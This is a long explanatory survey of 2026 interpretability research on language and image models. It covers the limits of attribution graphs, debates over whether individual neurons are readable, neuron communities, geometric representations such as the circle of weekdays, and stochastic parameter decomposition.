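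### What the graphs leave out

The rhyme example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their explanations of even those prompts cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One of the main reasons is that the method fixes the attention shares, so it can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues tried it on a prompt about Aunt Sally much like the one used earlier to introduce induction heads. The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" occurred before, but it omits the match with "Aunt", which is central to the mechanism and which researchers had already worked out in 2021. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World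 War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside the correct option but does not show how the model recognised that option as correct.

Errors can also hide the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text of this kind. This is a serious weakness for using the method on unusual inputs.

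Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew, a problem known as feature splitting. In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases, which might leave a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. A larger dictionary can therefore describe more of the activations while making it harder to see what different prompts have in common.

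The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be important. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why it invents an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an unknown one, a method that requires some idea of what to look for.

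Finally, each graph explains one token on one prompt. A reply of 500 tokens would need 500 graphs, and even together, those graphs would not explain how the model works in general. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read general connections directly from the transcoder's weights. They had some success with addition, where they could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. In most other areas they found the weights hard to understand, partly because many of the large ones connect features that are never active together.

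### Replications and work in 2026

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published an assessment, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, with researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. The collaborators had replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) announced the assessment along with open-source transcoders and a web tool for making graphs of Qwen3 4B, a small open model. Outsiders could now test the method instead of relying on Anthropic's examples. Successful replication did not settle whether the approach was worth pursuing, since the core contributors included Nanda, whose team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering later that year.

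Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a particularly useful replication because researchers already understood much of the mechanism. It studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire's transcoder had about 590,000 features and achieved 59 percent token accuracy, in line with Anthropic's result. Some of the transcoder's features were active just before larger numbers in a sequence, including a date in Roman numerals.

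But the features divided up the task differently from the neurons. One feature promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Goodfire chose its features from a graph of a single prompt, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a transcoder can find relevant features without showing how the model divides up the computation.

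By 2026, researchers had begun to add attention to the graphs. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of models, offers a tool from the OpenMOSS group that traces attention as well as features. This has not become standard. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, still keeps attention fixed. It also reports that training a transcoder directly for a higher replacement score, instead of for low reconstruction error, gave unstable and noisy results. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced through features.

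Other researchers have applied the method to images. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studied in the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders, without adding the errors back in. Across 10 sample prompts, the pictures kept their composition, objects and style, and lost mostly textures, small objects and sharp edges. In image classifiers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that transcoders could replace the late layers with little loss, but performance declined when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image. Cross-layer transcoders did about as well there as ordinary ones.

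These studies test the replacement as a whole. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that this matters more than reconstruction, because an explanation should account for the behaviour on its own and respond to changes as the original does. It also found that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's case studies using the model's own neurons, with similar results. If this holds widely, some of what researchers have learned from transcoders may not depend on a learned dictionary.

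### Coverage and prediction

These methods cover little of a whole model and a moderate share of what it does on selected prompts. In one example graph from the small research model, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61 percent of the influence on the output back through features to the words of the prompt. Most of the rest started from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was only 37 percent, so the cross-layer design is a real improvement. But both figures take the attention shares as given and apply to the graph before pruning. Most readers of the case studies see only simplified diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much these explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

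Small diagrams can also score poorly on faithfulness when researchers measure it. The survey on superposition describes earlier work in which the circuits researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21.

Prediction has a better record, at least over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by how strongly one influenced the other in the graph, and compared the ranking with the effects of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the effects.

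Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error, but they made predictions of the size of distant effects less accurate, and may have slightly worsened predictions of their direction. Adding features can therefore improve a method's coverage without improving its predictions.

All these predictions are about what happens when researchers interfere with the model on a prompt they have already analysed. Predicting its behaviour on new text is harder, and the old hand-made circuit still compares well with attribution graphs here. Wang and colleagues used a general rule about repeated names to work out what kind of sentence would mislead GPT-2 small. An attribution graph doesn't supply such a rule, so a researcher has to infer it from several graphs, or guess it from a single graph, and then test it on prompts that weren't used to make them.

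## Can individual neurons be understood after all?

If a network's own neurons are readable, researchers can study them directly, without a second network and the errors it introduces. In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are readable.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early work on deep networks started with neurons, and Tigges and colleagues cite several studies from the 2010s that matched individual neurons to recognisable concepts. The most famous exception is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and others described it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes this description to explain the problem to a general audience.

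The same 2020 paper described the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated neurons that detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network stored "car" across the dog neurons and that later neurons could recover it from them.

Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That year, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. After these results, learned dictionaries seemed to be the only way forward.

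### The V shape and recursive generalization

Cammarata now believes that he and his co-authors misread the cat-and-car neuron. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of opening the familiar grid of images and asking for the first time what single thing they might show. He almost immediately saw a V shape. Both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle narrow to a point.

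People can find something in common between almost any two objects, so this explanation is only interesting if it predicts something that "cats and cars" does not. It seems to, because the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table, which a detector for cats and cars would have no reason to do. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports this response, along with one to the nose of a bullet train, and says that round shapes inhibit the neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

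On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. Both sides can therefore agree that it responds to cats and cars, but they disagree about whether the combination is arbitrary.

Cammarata calls his general explanation recursive generalization. During training, a neuron acquires new meanings that branch off from those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

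Under superposition, a network puts two features in one neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one gives no clue to the other. If the second meaning instead grew out of the first, a researcher who knows the first has a reasonable chance of finding the second. In a leading language model, Cammarata found a neuron that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

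A chain of small steps might connect almost any two ideas, which would make the hypothesis very hard to refute. Training records provide a better test because they can show whether each new meaning appeared after the one it supposedly grew from. Cammarata proposed the idea in a 2021 paper without having watched neurons develop. He has now watched them and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

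His other main evidence is a new version of InceptionV1. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. He then retrained the model with architectural improvements developed later to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He now judges 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the problem should have persisted in a model of the same size.

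He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, for idealised data made of sparse and distinct concepts, the best code gives each concept its own neuron if there are enough neurons and their activations cannot be negative. With too few neurons, the best code spreads concepts over many of them, but Cammarata's small image models apparently did not do this. Training may not find the best code, or real images may differ from the idealised data, since concepts such as "car" and "sports car" overlap.

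Cammarata says that in the circuit of cars and dogs, no later neuron reads the combination that was supposed to store the car. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind. He still presents the whole account as a working hypothesis.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many readers compared this with the 1.7 percent from 2023, but thezvi warns that the two figures measure different things.

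Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata also used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, the model used for the 1.7 percent figure. This third figure helps separate the causes of the difference.

| | 2023 | 2026 recheck | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| Standard | Most generous measure of the 2023 project | One main meaning | One main job |
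| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The first two columns cover the same model, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. The sampling error for 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points either way, much smaller than the uncertainty about what counts as "one main meaning."

Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how weak an activation one still counts, and on whether one treats, for instance, closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool also reported several seemingly unrelated functions for this neuron, but often the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

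The neuron that Shone and Dunlap found promoting "John" in two unrelated contexts is similar. Such examples show that researchers should look at a neuron's output before calling it polysemantic. But a single output isn't enough to make a neuron understandable, because even a neuron with arbitrary inputs adds a fixed vector to the stream. The "John" neuron is informative because its output is readable and makes sense in both contexts.

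*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a study of several kinds of language model, provides evidence against the 90 percent figure. It found that even the neurons most important for one concept consistently responded to others, though different concepts tended to produce different strengths of activation, with little overlap. This finding and the 90 percent figure could both be right if a neuron has one clear meaning when strongly active and others when weakly active. The share of "clean" neurons would then depend mainly on how much the weak activations matter.

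### How a SwiGLU neuron works

Tigges and colleagues published the technical companion to Cammarata's essay in November. They studied SwiGLU neurons, which are more complicated than neurons with a simple ReLU because each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives the formula for a whole layer:

MLP(*h*) = *W*_down (σ(*W*_gate *h*) ⊙ *W*_up *h*)

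Here *h* is the vector that the layer receives, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The function σ, known as Swish or SiLU, is σ(*z*) = *z* / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For a single neuron *i*, the formula becomes

*a*ᵢ = σ(*g*ᵢ · *h*) × (*u*ᵢ · *h*)

where *g*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the neuron's rows of *W*_gate and *W*_up. The neuron then adds *a*ᵢ times its column of *W*_down to the stream.

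If the gate reading *g*ᵢ · *h* is 3, σ gives 2.86. The activation is then about 5.7 when the up reading *u*ᵢ · *h* is 2, and about −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate reading is −3, σ gives −0.14, so an up reading of 2 produces an activation of only −0.28. The gate therefore mostly controls whether the neuron is active, and the up reading controls the sign. This is why Cammarata's audit counts poles rather than whole neurons.

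If both readings are negative, the result is positive, though usually small. Tigges and colleagues discuss using these "double-negative" activations to restore reasoning after weak activations are removed. This suggests that a small increase in average loss can understate the damage to a particular ability.

### What Tigges and colleagues tested

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and every token also passes through one shared expert. In the ablation example given earlier, removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9 percent. They also found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If so, explaining only the strong activations covers most of what matters to the average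 prediction.

To count a neuron's functions, the paper traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output in different contexts, rather than only checking whether the texts that activate it look alike. It then grouped the resulting subcircuits into clusters called modes. A neuron might respond to two apparently unrelated topics but interact with the same neurons in both cases, which would count as one mode.

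Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal importance than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes. "Most" is a weaker claim than Cammarata's 90 percent, although the two use different criteria.

The study includes baselines made from random directions, because any direction in a space of activations has some texts that activate it most strongly, and a clustering procedure will usually find some clusters among them. For neurons to be the right unit, they must have fewer modes than directions with no special role in the network.

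The last set of tests concerned descriptions in ordinary language. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description, and another model used this description to predict the neuron's behaviour. Three results stand out:

- In a detection test, the second model judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
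- In a simulation test, the model predicted the activation on each token. Within the range of strong activations, putting back the predicted values restored 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.
- The descriptions also allowed a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test resembles Gao's metric for features, applied to one neuron at a time. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and the best achievable replacement would remove 0.08 of that increase. A score of 73 percent would then mean that the description removes about 0.058.

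### Why 95 percent accuracy can be a weak result

The detection test is much easier to pass than it sounds if a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of every 1,000. Researchers collect 100 passages in which it is active and 100 random ones, and a judge correctly classifies 95 of each, for an accuracy of 95 percent.

Now suppose the judge uses the same description on a million ordinary passages, and the neuron is active in 1,000 of them. The judge correctly picks 950 of those, but it also wrongly picks 5 percent of the other 999,000, or 49,950 passages. The neuron is active in fewer than 2 percent of the 50,900 passages the judge picks.

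The judge might make most of its errors by missing active passages instead. If it raised only one false alarm per 1,000 random passages, it could miss nearly 10 percent of the active ones and still be 95 percent accurate. On the million passages, it would then correctly flag about 900 active passages and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so more than half of its positive predictions would still be wrong. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show which of these cases applies.

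Random text also makes it hard to notice that a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron is active only for the Titanic, but its description is "ships". Every passage about the Titanic fits the description, and hardly any random passage mentions a ship, so the judge gets nearly everything right. But if ships appear in one passage out of 100 and the Titanic in one out of 10,000, the description predicts activity 100 times too often. Including passages about other ships in the test would expose the mistake.

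Balanced tests of this kind are common. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, gives a model 20 examples per neuron, ten in which the neuron is active and ten in which it is silent. Such tests are useful for comparing two sets of neurons under the same conditions, but they do not show how reliable a description would be for someone monitoring ordinary text.

Simulation is a harder test because it requires predicting the neuron's activation on every token, and writing text that strongly activates the neuron is also informative. But either test can miss a second meaning that the description omits. A well-designed text about Colorado would strongly activate the Colorado neuron even if the researchers didn't know that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

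### Larger models need more neurons

inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity measurement in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons, and six were mixture-of-experts models. For each model, the study fixed the allowed increase in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

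In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
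| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These shares are well above the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept in their main test, partly because they left the shared expert untouched. When the shared expert is included, their model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12 percent to stay within the same loss.

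The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert receives only some of the tokens, so its neurons might respond to few distinct tokens because they receive so few. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study does not yet include the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

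The study counted neurons without interpreting them, so its results don't refute the claim that individual neurons have clear meanings. They do limit how much clear meanings would help, because even with perfect labels, someone would have 286,000 labelled neurons to consider for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model. Many of these neurons may have little to do with a particular question about the output, though, since the procedure selects neurons by how strongly they are active, not by how they affect the answer.

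### Finding neurons that work together

A better selection method can find much smaller groups of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions. Across ten million prompts, they estimated each neuron's influence on the model's most likely next token. They then connected neurons that were influential together more often than expected by chance, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups they call communities.

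Each community had to pass three tests on new prompts. First, removing it had to change the prediction substantially. Second, keeping it while removing nearly all other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction almost intact. Third, removing the community along with those other neurons had to make a real difference to the prediction, because otherwise a community could pass the second test just by being in layers that hardly matter. The last two tests left in place a few neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts.

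One community has six neurons, spread over six layers, and makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they chose regardless of whether the community passed the tests on them. They measured how much the model's output probabilities changed using KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the generally influential neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

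This example also shows why describing neurons one at a time can mislead. One neuron in the last of the six layers reproduces much of the community's effect alone, yet removing only that neuron changes almost nothing because the others compensate, so a researcher might conclude that it does not matter. In another community, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore have to test combinations of neurons to find out how a group works.

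Communities of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. When Shilov and colleagues required a community to explain at least twelve layers, the figure fell to 3.3 percent. For an "explained" prompt, they have therefore accounted for part of the computation, while the rest of the model, including all its attention heads, runs as usual.

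The behaviours are mostly simple. Of the communities that a language model classified, 42.3 percent dealt with common phrases and 19.5 percent with making particular tokens less likely. Only 3.7 percent dealt with retrieval and computation, such as copying a name or adding numbers. Shilov and colleagues caution that these labels may be wrong or too broad, and cite earlier work that found errors in automatically generated explanations of neurons. Their method also examines only the last position in a prompt, so it cannot find groups that work across several words, and it may have missed many communities.

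### The reception and the main objections

Some readers were very enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay, and one OpenAI employee thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that much of the enthusiasm came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Gao, thought the essay was merely fine.

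Chris Potts of Stanford University was much more critical. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. He said this before the technical companion appeared with added measurements, so "hunch" no longer fairly describes the evidence on sparsity and descriptions. It still fits the broader claim that understanding most neurons might be most of what researchers need, which Cammarata himself calls highly speculative.

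Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on theoretical AI safety, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. His figure does not necessarily contradict the 90 percent, because someone might know the main function of most neurons and still have almost no idea how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer.

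Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This is partly a matter of definition. But if a neuron means both "iy" and "do it yourself", later layers need other information to tell which one is present, whether or not the meanings are historically related. An explanation of the network has to include that information. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge the problem and include two case studies of circuits that separate a neuron's different meanings.

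Cammarata has replied that some people have taken his claims too far, and that what he announced has limits and is not a full solution. He also agrees with Nanda's other main concern, that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### How the neuron research does on the five tests

This approach's best result is that it has worked in many different models. Researchers have found readable neurons in an image model, in GPT-2 XL and in recent Qwen models, and Cammarata reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters. The replication in 23 models supports the narrower claim that larger models use a smaller share of their neurons. Labels for one model's neurons do not automatically apply to another's, but Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work that found some families of neurons in several separately trained GPT-2 models.

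How much of a network has been explained depends on the measure. Most neurons may have a label, but by the strictest large-scale causal test so far, part of the computation has been explained on about a tenth of prompts. Nobody has yet replaced all of a large language model's neurons with values predicted from their descriptions, as Gao's metric would require.

The research partly meets the prediction test. Researchers can often use a description of a neuron to predict when it will be strongly active, and they can use the six-neuron community to predict correctly what happens to new sentences ending in "an" when they remove it. Predicting how the whole model will behave in an unfamiliar situation is much harder, and there is little evidence that they can do it.

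It does not provide assurance. A model with one million neurons has two million poles, so the 2 to 4 percent not yet understood would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Even a neuron with a good description may have a rare mode that nobody has seen.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that the most active neurons explain most of an MLP's computation and are about as interpretable as transcoder features. The main advantage of neurons over learned dictionaries is that they stay the same once a model is trained. The transcoder features that do not correspond to neurons vary from one training run to another, but they also represent many interpretable concepts that single neurons do not. A researcher who looked only at neurons could miss these concepts.

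## Could the basic parts be shapes or pieces of the weights?

A neuron and a dictionary item are each described by one direction in activation space and one number for its strength. Some concepts don't fit that form easily. "Day of the week" has seven values in a repeating order, and a model could use that order to work out which day comes three days after Friday. Some researchers therefore propose that the basic parts of a network are whole regions of activation space. Others look for the parts in the weights.

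### Days on a circle

Suppose a model stores the days of the week in two dimensions, as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51.4, and so on to Friday at 205.7. Moving forward one day is then always the same rotation, and adding days means adding angles. Three days is a rotation of 154.3 degrees, so three days after Friday is at 205.7 + 154.3 = 360 degrees, which is Monday.

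A circle with ten positions can handle the last digit of a sum in the same way. The number 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2. But the circle alone doesn't keep track of the tens. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz describes models as representing numbers on a helix, which keeps the repeating ones digit but also records how far along the number line a number is. His guest, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam, contrasts the circle of days with a separate rule for each day, which he compares to spaghetti code.

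A sparse autoencoder can only describe the circle with single directions, and its loss favours a separate direction for each day. Four items pointing right, left, up and down could reconstruct every day exactly, but most days would need two of them, and their strengths would add up to 1.27 on average. Seven items, one for each day, would also reconstruct every day exactly, and each day would need only one item with a strength of 1. The seven items have a lower sparsity penalty, so training would tend to produce them.

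A continuous quantity such as hue doesn't have a natural number of pieces. If seven evenly spaced dictionary items cover a circle of radius 1 and only the nearest is active, the squared error is at most 0.19. With 14 items the maximum is 0.05, and with 70 it is 0.002. The number of "hue features" a researcher finds therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, which is one way feature splitting can arise.

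The labels also leave out the items' order. The angles between the items' directions preserve it, but someone reading a list of seven labels would not see a circle. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, May 2026) argues that researchers must understand such shapes together with the computations a network performs on them. The paper compares single autoencoder features to the blind men who each feel one part of an elephant.

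### Do models use these shapes?

The post belongs to Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), whose examples include circles for days, a surface for colours and the tree of life in a model's representations of genomes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a simple way to look for such shapes. The researchers wrote sentences that differed mainly in one thing, such as the weekday. When they plotted the model's activations along the directions of greatest variation, they often saw curves.

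But some curve will pass through any seven points, so the more important evidence comes from steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output. When the same researchers moved activations smoothly from the centre of one value's cluster to the centre of the next, the model's answers also changed smoothly on tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code.

A straight line from Monday to Friday cuts across the circle, and its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. Balsam thinks this explains why steering along a single direction often works only within a narrow range of strengths, with no effect below it and gibberish above it. He says following the curve has also let Goodfire control properties of proteins that it had struggled to control before.

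An experiment in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) is especially informative because the researchers made up the shape. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a grid and prompted a language model with the words in the order of a random walk on the grid. The model learned from the prompt to predict neighbouring words. The researchers fitted one surface to the model's activations and another to its output probabilities, and both matched the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the activation surface controlled one dimension of the grid independently of the other. The model can hardly have memorised this arrangement during training, since the words were arbitrary. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, who work on the same question at Goodfire, stress that a path through activation space could instead have produced messy, unrelated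 changes in the output.

In all these cases, the researchers had already chosen the concept. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a method that finds shapes without such a choice, the block-sparse featurizer. A sparse autoencoder gives each direction its own strength, whereas the featurizer groups directions into blocks and reconstructs an activation as

*x̂* = Σ_b *D*_b *z*_b

Here *D*_b holds the directions in block *b*, and *z*_b is a short list of numbers. Only a few blocks are active at a time, but an active block can use all its numbers. A block with two directions could represent the whole circle of days. Its activity would mean "some day of the week", and its two numbers would show which one.

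A single block as large as the activation vector could reconstruct every activation without explaining any of them, so a fair comparison has to count the extra numbers that larger blocks use. *Structuring Sparsity* does this by measuring the length of the whole description. All three versions of the featurizer described activations more compactly than methods based on single directions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. One concept, for faces, had separate regions for the nose and the eyes.

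Those concepts are visual. Language may be harder, because days, colours and temperatures have a familiar order, but it is much less clear what shape to expect for sarcasm or legal advice. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that purely linear representations were often inadequate in its experiments, but left open how to extend the findings to broader natural language. Directions are still useful even if features have shapes. Balsam accepts that a model can still read a feature out of the residual stream with a linear calculation, and regards the geometry as a generalisation of the older view.

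### How to split the weights

A circle in the activations doesn't show which weights turn Monday into Tuesday. Parameter decomposition, the rival approach that Sharkey's team has been developing, starts with the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of components:

*W* ≈ Σᵢ *U*ᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ

Component *i* measures its input along the direction *V*ᵢ and outputs a multiple of *U*ᵢ. It is therefore a matrix of rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. A weight matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that share neurons.

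The three arrows from the superposition example form a matrix with two rows and three columns, which turns the values of three features into a stored pair of numbers. Its natural components are the columns, each of which is one feature's arrow. If only A is present, the columns for B and C are multiplied by zero, so removing them doesn't change the result.

Many other sums would give the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. A small auxiliary network estimates each component's importance *g*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, on the current input. Training then multiplies the component by

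*m*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ + (1 − *g*ᵢ) *r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 stays whole. One with importance 0 may stay, disappear or shrink by any amount. If *W*′ is the sum of the components after this masking, *f* is the network and *N* is the number of weights, the objective is

‖*W* − Σᵢ *U*ᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ‖² / *N* + β₁ *D*(*f*(*x*, *W*′), *f*(*x*, *W*)) + β₂ Σᵢ |*g*ᵢ|ᵖ

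plus an auxiliary term that masks one layer at a time. The squared difference makes the components add up to the original weights. *D* measures how far the masked network's output is from the original's, so this term penalises calling a component unimportant when the output depends on it. The sum of importances keeps the number of components needed for each input low. Simplicity needs no term of its own here, because every component is rank-one.

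An easier test is to remove all the unimportant components together and check that the output stays the same, but this can mislead. If one component adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which someone creates a separate component for each training text to reproduce the model's answer to that text. Used one at a time, these components would match the model perfectly but reveal nothing about how it works. Testing with random masks reveals the problem because the masks leave the other components partly switched on, which makes the answer wrong.

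### From toy models to a language model

Researchers can test the method on toy models because they often know the right answer in advance. One such model stored five features in two dimensions, and the 2025 study gave the method 20 components. After training, five components pointed in the same directions as the five features (a cosine similarity of 1.000), and the other 15 had shrunk almost to nothing. The method did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions.

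Another toy network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons by spreading each function over several of them. The method divided the incoming weights into 100 components, one for each function. It also recovered functions spread over two or three layers.

The outgoing weights of the network with 50 neurons are a less clear success, because the right answer was not known beforehand. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey were originally unsure whether to expect one mechanism for each function or a single large one. An older method had found 100 mechanisms, and theirs found one. They concluded that theirs was right, partly because it reproduced the network's computations more cleanly, which is a reasonable argument.

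For the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues added adversarial masks, chosen by a search procedure to do the most damage, and a penalty on components that are important too often. They then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the embedding and unembedding. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available components, and an average of 205 were important for any one token.

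The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use (counted slightly differently) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number in use grew as the dictionary got larger.

The components also explain some of what attribution graphs leave out. One component of a query matrix and one of a key matrix together make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query component greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query components changed it very little. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

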